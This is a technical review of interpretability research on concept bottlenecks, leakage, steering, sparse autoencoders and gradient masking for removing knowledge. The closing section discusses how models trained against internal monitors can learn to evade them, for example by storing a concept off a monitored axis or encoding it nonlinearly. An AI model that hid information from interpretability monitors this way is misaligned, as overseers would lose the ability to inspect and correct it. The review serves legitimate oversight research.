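Constraining one part of a network doesn't stop information from passing through another part. On MPI3D, for example, one type of model that rounds its scores had a task accuracy of 24.2%, about the same as Almudévar and colleagues' strictest model. But its embedding before rounding still had 28.2% leakage, as much as in an ordinary bottleneck, so rounding had only kept the classifier from using the leaked information.

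Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector as well as a score, and the final classifier uses the vectors. When Parisini and colleagues strengthened the training on concepts, leakage disappeared from the scores, but the vectors carried more information about other concepts. Someone checking only the scores would have thought the model had improved. In earlier work on the bird images, removing up to 90% of the concepts left a concept embedding model's accuracy essentially unchanged.

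A bypass can also make a leakage score misleadingly low. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for an ordinary bottleneck and 0.002 for an energy-based one, which scored lower because it predicted the answer from the image without using its concepts. Almudévar and colleagues looked for hidden factors in the whole embedding and found 47.1% leakage in this type of model on Shapes3D, compared with 18.1% in an ordinary bottleneck. Steerling-8B's residual and unlabelled concepts also let information bypass the labelled concepts, though its designers report how much passes through the residual.

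### Softmax linear units

The same thing happened in an early attempt to make the neurons of language models readable. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the usual activation function with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's values into positive shares that add up to 1. Multiplying each value by its share lets large values suppress small ones. A concept stored on one neuron, as (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread over four neurons, as (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). This favors giving each concept its own neuron.

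With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a normalisation step, which subtracts the average from the layer's values and divides by their spread. This also reverses much of the suppression. For example, SoLU shrinks (1, 1, 0, 0) to (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but normalisation turns both vectors into (1, 1, −1, −1). Overlapping concepts could therefore survive as weak activations that normalisation restored to full strength. The people judging the neurons saw only the activations before normalisation.

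Those judges were some of the authors, and they did not know which model each neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They called a neuron interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to 60%. In the largest model, which had 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, it rose only from 33% to 42%.

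Elhage and colleagues later warned that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. Strong activations may all have one meaning while weak ones have many, and a design that rewards clean strong activations can widen that gap. Their model had such a design, so the measure was least reliable for the model they most needed to evaluate.

Later results, including those of Arora and colleagues, make ordinary neurons look more useful for interpretation than they did in 2022, even without a special activation function. Tigges and colleagues found that one recent model depended little on its weak activations, but this doesn't show that the same is true of models with softmax linear units, whose normalisation step can amplify such activations.

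### Asking people

Guide Labs had people evaluate the names in Steerling-8B's concept library in two phases, first with nine annotators and 100 concepts, then with eight annotators and 34 concepts. Machine-written names were rated 3.98 on average, compared with 3.50 for names written by people. Automatic naming therefore seems good enough for a library too large to name by hand.

However, the annotators compared names with lists of words, not with the model's behaviour. "Contract law" may be a good name for a list containing "clause" and "breach", but the activation with that label could still respond to formal writing in general, or have little influence on the answer. A good name is therefore weaker evidence than even the probes that *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* criticises, because it doesn't show that the information can be read from the model.

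Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, asked people to match a target output by adjusting a model's latent dimensions and watching the output change. In the original colour network, someone could change purple to dark red by lowering the second coordinate from 0.6 to 0. In the turned network, the same change requires adjusting both coordinates together, from (0.14, 0.99) to (0.57, 0.57). On artificial data, success at the task distinguished disentangled models from entangled ones more reliably than the other approaches tried in the paper.

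This test doesn't require names for the dimensions, and a person cannot pass it just by inventing a plausible story about one. But it only suits models with a few dimensions, because nobody could explore 33,732 concepts this way.

Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, instead used human judgements to check an automatic score that can then be applied to many concepts. Participants saw images that strongly activated a concept in one representation and chose which of two other sets of images belonged to the matching concept in another representation. For concepts with good scores, the odds of a correct choice were 2.75 times those for a control without alignment and 1.5 times those for concepts that were well extracted but poorly aligned. If people were right 60% of the time on the control, for instance, they would be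 right about 80% of the time on concepts with good scores. The study supports using the score to measure whether concepts correspond, but not whether either model relies on them.

### Which test answers which doubt

High concept accuracy doesn't show that a score responds to the right evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues found that scores for a bird's wing pattern depended on the whole bird, even in separately trained models, though they cautioned that the tools for tracing this evidence may be unsuitable. Alshami and colleagues repeated the check with newer models. On the bird images, one tracing method placed 26% to 40% of the evidence inside the correct region and another placed 53% to 68% there, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

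A test that changes the image avoids this problem. Alshami and colleagues used artificial bird pictures in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in 28% to 34% of cases, worse than chance. They had probably memorised which attributes go with which species, since ordinary test images rarely show a species without its usual attributes.

| Doubt | Test | What a good result leaves open |
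|---|---|---|
| The labelled part may not contain the concept | Predict the concept from it | It may contain other information too |
| It may contain something else | Compare its information with that of the true concept | A code may be spread over several parts |
| It may respond to the wrong evidence | Change only the concept in the input | Other kinds of input may still mislead it |
| The model may not use it | Remove or correct it and observe the output | The concept may have a copy elsewhere |
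| The concept may also be stored elsewhere | Train a new classifier or decoder on everything else | A stronger one might find it |
| People may not be able to use it | Have them reach a target by changing it | The task may be harder in a larger space |

Removing a labelled part of the space can also reveal that it contains something its label doesn't mention. When Fraser and Wielopolski deleted the axis for red, they also damaged cyan. Testing how well the axis predicted red would not have shown this. Cloud and colleagues looked for copies of the labelled information in the other half of the encoding by training new decoders on that half.

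Alshami and colleagues add three of their measures to get a single "intervention risk": leakage, poor grounding in the image, and the extent to which several scores match the same concept. They describe it as a rough summary that doesn't replace the separate results. A model whose scores all depend on the wrong part of the image could get the same total as one whose scores depend on the right part but reveal the answer in their last digits. The first might fail on unfamiliar images, and the second might fail when someone corrects a concept.

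## Whether imposed structure makes steering more precise

Even if a labelled direction represents only its own concept, editing it may not change a model's output as a user wants. Supporters of imposed structure expect built-in directions to steer more precisely because the model uses them to make predictions.

### What counts as good steering

A good edit produces the intended change, leaves other concepts alone and keeps the output fluent. An edit can do the first very well and fail at the other two. In this invented example, someone asks a model how to reset a password and steers it towards formal language. The scores run from 0 to 2.

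| Edit | Answer | Formality | Instructions still correct | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Just click 'Forgot password' and check your email." | 0 | yes | 2 |
| Mild | "Please select 'Forgot password' and consult your email." | 1 | yes | 2 |
| Strong | "Pursuant hereto, kindly hereby kindly remit the undersigned." | 2 | no | 0 |

Researchers often combine the target and fluency scores into a harmonic mean, 2/(1/a + 1/b), which is low if either score is low. The mild edit gets 1.33 and the strong one gets 0. But a fluent, formal answer with the wrong instructions would get a perfect 2, because the harmonic mean doesn't include side effects.

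### Injecting Steerling-8B's own vectors

To steer Steerling-8B towards a named concept c, Guide Labs scales the concept's learned embedding to length 1, giving e_c, and adds it to the model's embedding h at every masked position, in every layer from a chosen one onwards:

h ← h + γe_c

The same strength γ affects some concepts more than others, because their vectors align differently with the final matrix W. Guide Labs therefore sets

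γ = τ / max_y(e_c·W_y)

where τ is the same for all concepts and the maximum is over all tokens y in the vocabulary. If τ is 4, a concept with a maximum alignment of 0.5 gets a strength of 8, and one with a maximum of 2 gets a strength of 2. In both cases, a single addition just before the final matrix would raise the most affected token's score by 4. Additions in earlier layers accumulate and pass through nonlinear computation, so this only makes the strengths roughly comparable.

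Suppression has an extra problem. Subtracting a concept's contribution from the output scores lowers the words that align with it but raises any word that points the opposite way. When Guide Labs subtracted a concept for academic and commercial publishing, unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints" rose. A gate prevents this by ignoring negative alignments:

score(y) ← score(y) − s × max(0, e_c·W_y)

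The table uses invented scores and a suppression strength s of 2.

| Word | Alignment with "publishing" | Original score | Plain subtraction | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| journal | 1.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| the | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| breakpoints | −0.8 | 3 | 4.6 | 3 |

With plain subtraction, "breakpoints" becomes the most likely word. The gate solves only part of the problem, because Guide Labs also adds the concept's vector with a negative γ inside the model, without a gate. The direct effect of this ungated step on the scores is much like that of plain subtraction. The gated step also lowers the score of "journal" when the word means a diary.

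### Training a model to respond to edits

Guide Labs tested steering towards 72 randomly chosen concepts. A separate language model rated each 128-token continuation from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality. For comparison, Guide Labs tried prompting by putting the concept's name and description before the text.

| Version of Steerling-8B | Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
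|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | none | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained | prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained | steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Short further training | steering | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| Short further training with steering phases | steering | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final mid-trained model | steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the pretrained model, steering expressed the concept more strongly than prompting but produced much worse text. About a third of the less frequent concepts never became active in the concept layer at any steering strength. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* attributes both problems to pretraining, when the model never received an injected vector. This weakens the argument that a built-in direction is naturally easier to steer with. Steerling-8B uses its concept embeddings only after the last transformer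 layer, so pretraining never required the earlier layers to interpret them.

Guide Labs then added four short training phases in which it injected concepts into the model. The phases used about 400 million tokens, labeled with the concepts they expressed. One loss term, −log k_c, rewarded a high activation k_c for the injected concept. Another rewarded the model for giving more probability to the concept's typical words, those much more common in text about the concept than in text generally. For example, "clause" would be typical of contract law if it made up one word in 1,000 in passages about contract law but one in 50,000 overall.

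Guide Labs ran the same 10-billion-token training with and without these phases to isolate their effect. All three steering scores improved with the phases, mostly because quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139. Benchmark scores hardly changed, with MMLU rising from 37.0% to 38.4% and grade-school maths falling from 43.1% to 41.5%. Training a model to respond to edits therefore seems to improve steering, at least in fluency, beyond what named directions alone provide.

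The final model's harmonic mean was still slightly below what prompting had achieved in the pretrained model. Prompting may also have improved with further training, so these results are not evidence that steering has an advantage over it. The final model's score fell from 1.148 to 0.963 when Guide Labs calculated the harmonic mean for each continuation before averaging, because some continuations expressed the concept but read badly, or read well without expressing it.

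Neither score measures side effects, so a continuation steered towards contract law could become more hostile without losing points. The test also didn't compare Steerling-8B's own vectors with a direction estimated after training, so it can't show whether its vectors work better.

### Adding named concepts to a sparse autoencoder

Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues made a more direct comparison in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). They fitted a sparse autoencoder with 65,536 features to CLIP, an image model that supplies the embeddings for LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures.

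Their interpretability score came from CLIP-Dissect, a tool that compares a feature's activations over many images with how well each concept name in a list matches those images. The name that best fits the activations becomes the feature's label, and the closeness of that fit is the score.

The steerability test asked LLaVA to describe a blank white image in one word while one feature was set to a high value. The score was the similarity in meaning between the answer and the feature's label. A feature labelled "dishwasher" made LLaVA answer "Dishwasher", but one labelled "file cabinet" made it answer "Fax".

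| | Low steerability | High steerability |
|---|---|---|
| Low interpretability | 36.3% | 25.0% |
| High interpretability | 19.9% | 18.8% |

About 81% of features were low on at least one score, but "low" only means below average, so many features had to be. When the researchers instead set the steerability threshold at the average for CLIP's own neurons, the share of features that did well on both scores rose from 18.8% to 29.1%. The two scores were also nearly unrelated. If they had been independent, 17.0% of features would have been above average on both, close to the actual 18.8%. Wang and colleagues also found a weak correlation in language models.

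The autoencoder also lacked many concepts that a user might want. Its features matched only 72.8% of one list of 4,729 visual concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues kept the 30,000 features with the highest combined scores and added about 2,200 for missing concepts. They trained the new features to match a CLIP classifier's predictions of which concepts each image contained. They also passed the rebuilt embedding back through the concept encoder and added a loss term that favored recovering the same concepts, which raised steerability by 2.9%.

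The researchers report average gains of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability across LLaVA, a version of LLaVA with a different image model, and the image generator UnCLIP. Steerability rose 27.5% for the original LLaVA but only 2.1% for UnCLIP. They report a 14.0% gain for the other version of LLaVA, but its scores rose from 0.179 to 0.192 and from 0.177 to 0.189, or about 7% each. Correcting this lowers the average steerability gain to about 12%.

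The results for separate groups of features in the original LLaVA show where the gain came from. The researchers measured steerability twice, once with all other features set to zero and once with them at their usual values for a white image.

| Features | Interpretability | Steerability, others at zero | Steerability, white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| All original features | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
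| Discarded | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| Added concepts | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Kept and added together | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The added concepts were easier to interpret than the kept features but steered less well, so including them slightly lowered average steerability. The average still rose, but only because poor features were discarded. Discarding them was bound to raise it because steerability was one of the criteria for keeping a feature.

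An autoencoder containing only chosen concepts scored 0.238 and 0.232 for steerability, so imposed concepts steered better than the average feature found without labels, but worse than the best ones. Imposed concepts are still useful when no existing feature represents what a user wants to control. For example, one added feature made LLaVA answer "mansion".

A one-word answer to a blank image gives little information about fluency or side effects. A concept that steers well in one system may also not steer well in another. Across 1,329 concepts that appeared in both LLaVA and UnCLIP, steerability in one had almost no correlation with steerability in the other (0.06), although the two systems also use different versions and layers of CLIP.

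### Following a model's own curves

Guide Labs and Kulkarni and colleagues both steer along straight lines, which can fail when a concept's values lie on a curve. If the days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, for example, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 from the centre, where no day stands out. Steering along the shorter arc would instead put the midpoint between Tuesday and Wednesday.

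Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested whether edits should follow such curves. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged its layer 28 embeddings for each answer. They then reduced the averages to 64 dimensions and fitted a smooth curve through them. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities. These also reflected the order of the days, because the model gave most of the probability it placed on wrong days to those near the correct one.

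If the two curves match, values that are far apart on one should be far apart on the other. The table shows how strongly two kinds of distance between embeddings correlated with distance along the output curve.

| Concept | Distance along the embedding curve | Straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

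Wurgaft and colleagues then moved embeddings from one value to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the most likely answer changed in order, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between values that were not neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated word was sometimes more likely than any single value of the concept.

They also measured how far the output probabilities strayed from the model's normal output curve, summed over the whole path. Straight-line steering strayed 2.8 times as far on average, with totals of 0.93 against 0.34 for weekdays and 13.49 against 5.21 for ages.

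To check the link in the other direction, the researchers chose a path along the output curve and searched for embeddings that would produce it. In all four tasks, those embeddings followed the fitted curve more closely than a straight line did. The match was only moderate for ages, with an R² of 0.47 compared with 0.24 for the line.

Another experiment tested for side effects. The researchers assigned arbitrary words to a 5 × 5 grid, and the model learned the layout from a long random walk through it. Moving an embedding across the fitted surface in one direction changed the predicted word's horizontal position in the grid but barely affected its vertical position, while moving it in a second direction did the opposite.

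The curve improves on a straight line only when an edit stops partway between two values, as adding a vector at moderate strength often does. Both paths begin and end at the same embeddings, so the curve has no advantage for fully replacing Monday with Thursday. Wurgaft and colleagues needed to know the order of the values to fit the curve, and they measured single-word answers, not the fluency of longer text. They leave abstract concepts such as flattery and refusal to future work.

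The results support matching an edit to the shape of a concept, but they don't show that a designer should impose the shape, because Llama learned all of these curves through ordinary training. Fel and colleagues' block-sparse featurizers might find suitable surfaces without prepared questions. A designer who imposed a circle would know in advance which path to follow, but only if the model used that circle to compute its answers.

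### Side effects of removing a concept

Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, measured side effects directly in three image models. They compared 16 ways of finding a concept direction after training. Each time, they removed the concept by projection and checked whether a classifier could still do its task. They defined collateral damage as the change in the classifier's accuracy on images that did not contain the concept, which would be zero for a perfect edit.

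An edit that does nothing also causes no damage, so success was measured separately, using pairs of images with and without an added watermark. For example, if the watermark lowers a classifier's accuracy from 90% to 50% and the edit raises it to 80%, the edit has recovered three-quarters of the lost accuracy.

The table compares three of the methods. The damage figures come from the image model DINOv2. The researchers removed attributes such as smiling and used a classifier to judge whether a face was male. The recovery figures come from another image model, SigLIP.

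| How the direction was found | Highest similarity to another concept's direction | Collateral damage (points) | Accuracy recovered: "husky" on cats | Accuracy recovered: "church" on goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, a linear classifier | 0.17 | 0.02 | 61% | 31% |
| Difference between averages | 0.82 | 15.3 | 89% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder features, weighted by detection accuracy | 1.00 | 0.01 | 76% | 34% |

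The difference between averages did by far the most damage on faces, probably because it includes other traits that tend to accompany the concept. Suppose one embedding axis represents lipstick and another represents being male. If 10% of people with lipstick and 60% of those without it are men, the difference between the averages is (1, −0.5). Projecting that direction out of (0, 1), a man without lipstick, gives (0.4, 0.8), so the edit makes him look less male and adds some lipstick. A classifier trained to detect lipstick can instead learn to ignore gender.

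The same simple method was much better at undoing watermarks in image pairs that differed only in the watermark. The support vector machine detected concepts more accurately in both settings but recovered less of the lost accuracy. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore warn against using detection accuracy to predict how well a direction will steer. None of the methods recovered much of the lost accuracy for blurred or noisy images, which suggests that removing one direction can't undo such changes.

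These results also complicate the case for spreading concepts apart, because the sparse autoencoder method caused the least damage on faces even though it gave different concepts nearly identical directions. Perhaps those directions had little to do with the classifier's task, in which case the edit may also have left the attributes largely in place. If it did, the low damage score would not show that the method steers precisely.

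### Direct comparisons of imposed and found structure

Showing that imposed structure improves steering requires comparing imposed directions with found ones on the same model and task, but few experiments do this.

| Experiment | What it compares | Imposed against found, on the same model and task? |
|---|---|---|
| Kulkarni and colleagues | chosen concepts and ordinary features | yes, but the structure is in the autoencoder, not the model |
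| Miller and colleagues' first-name swaps | features with and without an orthogonality penalty | partly, because both versions began with the same found features |
| Guide Labs' tests of Steerling-8B | built-in vectors, prompting and no steering | no |
| Fraser and Wielopolski's suppression of red | suppression and deletion of an anchored concept | no |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | curved and straight paths in ordinary models | no, both are found |
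| Zaigrajew and colleagues | 16 ways of finding a direction | no, all are found |

The two experiments that come closest to testing this question give modest support for imposing structure. Steering worked better with chosen concepts than with the average found feature, and the orthogonality penalty made it easier to insert a new first name. Neither experiment trained a model with the structure in place from the start.

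*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) compares a model with built-in features to an ordinary model with a sparse autoencoder. Both use the same procedure to choose which features to edit, averaging each feature's activation over texts with and without the concept and keeping the features whose average rises most when the concept is present. Neither side therefore benefits from a better way of choosing features, although the models and the edits still differ.

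Whether an imposed direction looks more precise can also depend on which found direction it is compared with. With DINOv2 on faces, changing only how the direction was found cut collateral damage from 15.3 points, using a difference between averages, to almost zero, using a support vector machine. An imposed direction could therefore look very precise next to the first and no better than the second. Researchers also disagree on the best way to find directions in language models. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, found that even simple methods steered better than sparse autoencoders, while *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that sparse autoencoders can outperform simple baselines.

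## Whether the structure holds in larger models and under further training

Evidence from small networks may not carry over to language models, which are larger and go through several rounds of training. Researchers have scaled some methods much further than others. Guide Labs trained a concept layer in a model with 8 billion parameters, and Hong and colleagues used six priors in one with 1.07 billion, but Gao and colleagues could not keep weight-sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Fraser and Wielopolski's anchors are the least scaled, since their main results come from networks with four or five latent dimensions.

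### Why a transformer is harder

In the colour autoencoder, everything the decoder receives about a colour passes through one narrow layer, so removing red there keeps it from reaching the decoder. A transformer has no such bottleneck, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, which also carries earlier information on to later layers. If a designer removes the Golden Gate Bridge from its reserved direction at layer 10, later layers may rebuild the concept from what remains, such as directions for San Francisco and suspension bridges.

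Attention provides another route for a removed concept to return. Suppose a text names the bridge and later refers to it as "it". Removing the bridge concept only from the embedding of "it" leaves the concept in the embeddings of the earlier words, and a later layer can copy it back. *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* lists both routes as open questions, along with where in the residual stream to anchor a concept and how many anchors a model can hold before they conflict.

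Labels are also less exact. A formula can measure how red a colour is, but people may disagree about whether a passage is deceptive, and a label for the whole passage doesn't identify which words make it deceptive. Guide Labs' labels applied to whole chunks of text, so the company had to label individual tokens before it could train Steerling-8B to respond to steering.

### Selective gradient masking

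Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved weights instead of directions so that they could remove a field of knowledge from a language model without finding every text about it. The usual approach, filtering the training data, depends on accurate labels. They cite a classifier for hazardous biology that catches 98% of the relevant text, but more than half of what it flags is harmless.

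Selective gradient masking, a form of gradient routing, sets aside a few attention heads and neurons in every transformer block and treats each text according to its label.

| Text | Change during training | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target field | Set the gradients of all other weights to zero | Reserved only |
| Confidently labelled as something else | Set the reserved weights to zero while the model reads the text | All others |
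| Unlabelled | None | All |

After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero. The training in the middle row prepares the model for this by leaving those weights out.

Cloud and colleagues' original version masked gradients at the activations, which also changed the gradients of earlier weights and let the target texts update the matrices that write each block's output to the residual stream. Selective gradient masking instead computes the full gradient first, then discards the part for the protected weights.

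### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and used an automatic classifier to assign each article one topic. Biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each block.

They compared the result with two filtered models. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. To make the losses comparable, they estimated how much less compute an ordinary model would need to perform as poorly. A high figure is therefore good for biology but bad for other subjects.

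| Test articles | Gradient masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95% | 96% |
| Medicine, chemistry, environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General knowledge | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. When loss on the other articles was equal, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter. Articles on medicine contain some biology, which the model can learn freely under the weak filter. A second experiment, which removed military knowledge, gave similar results.

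The compute penalty for general knowledge is 5% in this comparison, though the paper also gives it as 6%. The filtered models have negative penalties because they used the saved compute to train on more general text. Masking therefore lost about 14% of effective compute relative to the weak filter. The 99% figure for biology is less certain than the others because it corresponds to less compute than that of the smallest model used to fit the estimates.

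The masked model was also poor at biology before the deletion, with a penalty of 85%. A developer who wanted to give trusted users the full model would need looser masking. One model with looser masking had a penalty of 30% before deletion and 88% after it.

All these results concern prediction loss. The models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, and Shilov and colleagues expect that users could still supply the missing knowledge in a prompt.

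### Wrong labels and leakage

To control the labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained models with up to 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, then removed the models' ability in Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, masking removed this ability almost as well as a perfect filter would have. A filter that missed the same 1% did clearly worse. Masking also weakened the model's English somewhat, to about the level the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training.

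They measured leakage as the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would have to train on to predict Spanish as well as the model did after deletion, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish. In one run, 144 million Spanish tokens were unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.7%. In the largest model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and it fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

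That trend is encouraging, but the measure may understate leakage. Deleting weights can make a model assign very low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests but not in this one. English and Spanish are also easier to tell apart than, say, medicine and biology.

The experiments support Cloud and colleagues' idea of absorption, in which unlabelled examples also train the reserved region. Without masking, Spanish text changed the reserved weights much more than English text did. But it changed the other weights almost as much as English did, so the size of the updates alone does not explain the low leakage.

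### Training the knowledge back in

Shilov and colleagues also tested how quickly the Wikipedia models could relearn biology. They updated all the weights on an equal mixture of biology and other articles until the biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

| How biology was removed | Steps to relearn | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
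| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| RMU, which edits a finished model | 50 | 13 million |

The masked model started with a higher loss on general knowledge than the filtered models. When Shilov and colleagues matched the starting points by using filtered models from earlier in training, masking lasted about as long as the weak filter.

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to models as large as Qwen3-8B during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its answers. It puts the reserved weights in a small adapter added to a pretrained model. When a detector finds unwanted behaviour in an example, that example updates only the adapter, at double strength. This tests routing in a larger model, but not whether routing can organise a model of that size from the start of training.

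### The critical-period argument

Fraser's case for imposing structure early draws on *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, in which Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) trained image classifiers on blurred photographs, then on sharp ones for another 160 epochs (passes over the data). If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the networks never fully recovered, and their final error was up to three times as high. A 40-epoch period of blur did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, and little or none when it began much later.

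Achille and colleagues explain this by a loss of plasticity. Early in training, the division of work between a network's layers can still change, but later the strength of each layer's connections stays roughly constant even if the data change. The effect was larger in deeper networks, and *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found it in networks with no nonlinear operations.

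An early anchor should last if early structure is hard to change, but the experiments on this tested missing information rather than imposed layouts. Networks that began with upside-down images or shuffled labels recovered quickly. An anchor changes where a network represents a concept without hiding any detail in the input, so it may be as easy to undo as the effects of the upside-down images.

### Switching the structure term off

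Whether a layout lasts should also depend on whether the task favours a different one. Let c be the cosine between red and its anchor. Suppose the task loss is k(c − 0.2)², so that the task favours 0.2, and the anchor term adds λ(1 − c). The total is smallest at

c = 0.2 + λ/(2k)

which is 0.8 if λ = 1.2k. When the designer sets λ to zero, training moves c back towards 0.2. If each step closes 1% of the gap, c is 0.42 after 100 steps and almost 0.2 after 500. If the task has no preference, as with a rotation of the whole space, nothing in the task loss pulls c back.

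The colour experiments offer one sign that the structure can persist. The loss term that cleared other colours from red's axis had faded almost to zero halfway through training, yet deleting the axis at the end did not harm those colours, which shows they were still off it. However, the task and data did not change over that period.

Hong and colleagues provide more direct tests, because they usually switched their priors off after 40% of training. The results differ by concept. In small models with six priors, accuracy on numbers was still 33.9 points ahead at the end of training. When the prior for physical dimensions was used alone, accuracy fell by 32.9 points after it was switched off. In longer runs, the match between the embeddings and the target lattice fell from at least 0.96 to between 0.75 and 0.79.

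The torus also faded. With only the torus prior, the model's accuracy reached 96% to 99%, then fell to between 80% and 86% and finished 12.2 points below a model that never had the prior. The training data still included problems about both concepts, so continued practice was not enough to preserve the gains.

The structure disappeared fastest in a test with 50 numbers that had not previously appeared in arithmetic problems. Models solved 94% of new problems containing these numbers while the prior supplied their coordinates, compared with 21% without the prior. Within about 2,000 steps of switching the prior off, ordinary training had overwritten the coordinates and accuracy had fallen.

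Keeping all six priors on until the end avoided much of this decline. Final accuracy was 12.3 points higher on dimensions, 9.4 on the torus and 38.5 on the grid than when the priors stopped at 40%. A developer can keep the priors on during pretraining, but someone who later fine-tunes the model may leave them out.

A structure term can keep helping after it is switched off. Howe (2026), in *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?*, trained small transformers on addition modulo 97, a task that networks usually memorise long before they can solve new examples. Howe's term drew together the embeddings of sums with the same answer. When the term was on for only the first 2,000 of up to 50,000 epochs, all ten runs learned to generalise, typically 2.7 times sooner than without it. When it stayed on throughout, eight of ten runs generalised, typically 1.25 times sooner. Howe did not measure whether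 the embeddings kept their layout.

### Steerling-8B after instruction tuning

Guide Labs kept the structure terms in Steerling-8B's training as the data changed from pretraining to mid-training to fine-tuning on conversations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports the same four measures after each stage.

| Measure | Better direction | Pretraining | Mid-training | Instruction tuning |
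|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | lower | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Dependence between known and unknown parts | lower | 1.907 | 1.546 | 2.863 |
| Concept contribution | higher | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.893 |
| Known concept alignment (1–5) | higher | 3.73 | 3.77 | 3.81 |

The named concepts kept their meanings, as far as the alignment score can measure. But the unlabelled part came to share more information with them. This dependence rose by 85%, more than undoing the improvement from mid-training. Guide Labs does not know the cause, but suggests that concepts may appear differently in conversations than in ordinary documents.

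These results do not show what would happen without the structure terms. Guide Labs switched them off only during four short steering phases early in mid-training, and took its measurements long after switching them back on. If someone fine-tuned the public model without them, each score would still split exactly into its parts, because the architecture guarantees that, but the concept names could stop matching what the activations represent.

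### Whether shaping a model teaches it to hide

Some critics object to any training that depends on a model's internal state. A developer who trains on what an interpretability tool detects may teach the model to keep information where the tool can't find it. Research has found that models trained against internal monitors can learn to evade them while keeping the behaviour the monitors were meant to detect.

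Fraser replies in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* that anchoring adds no pressure against representing any concept. It only encourages the network to put a concept in a particular place if the network represents it at all. For labelled examples, the anchor term even rewards the network for making the concept easy to detect.

This is true of the simpler anchored design but needs a qualification for the isolated one, which allows clean deletion. Early in training, the isolated design pushes every example off the reserved axis, including red ones. The network still has to reconstruct red, so for a while the loss favors representing red anywhere except on the axis a monitor would later check.

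The anchor term then pulls the embedding of red back towards the anchor. In the colour network, unit length helps to prevent a leftover copy of red in the other coordinates, because they are all zero when an embedding lies exactly on the anchor. A transformer could keep a copy of a concept in another layer or at another word's position, where this constraint does not apply. Training new probes on those layers and positions would test for such a copy.

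Steerling-8B's independence loss creates a similar pressure throughout training. The model could satisfy the loss by encoding information about named concepts nonlinearly in the unlabelled part, because the loss detects only linear relationships. This objection applies less to selective gradient masking, because that method controls which weights learn from a text and does not penalise any embedding. The objection would apply more if a developer used the reserved weights as a monitor and trained the model to keep them inactive.
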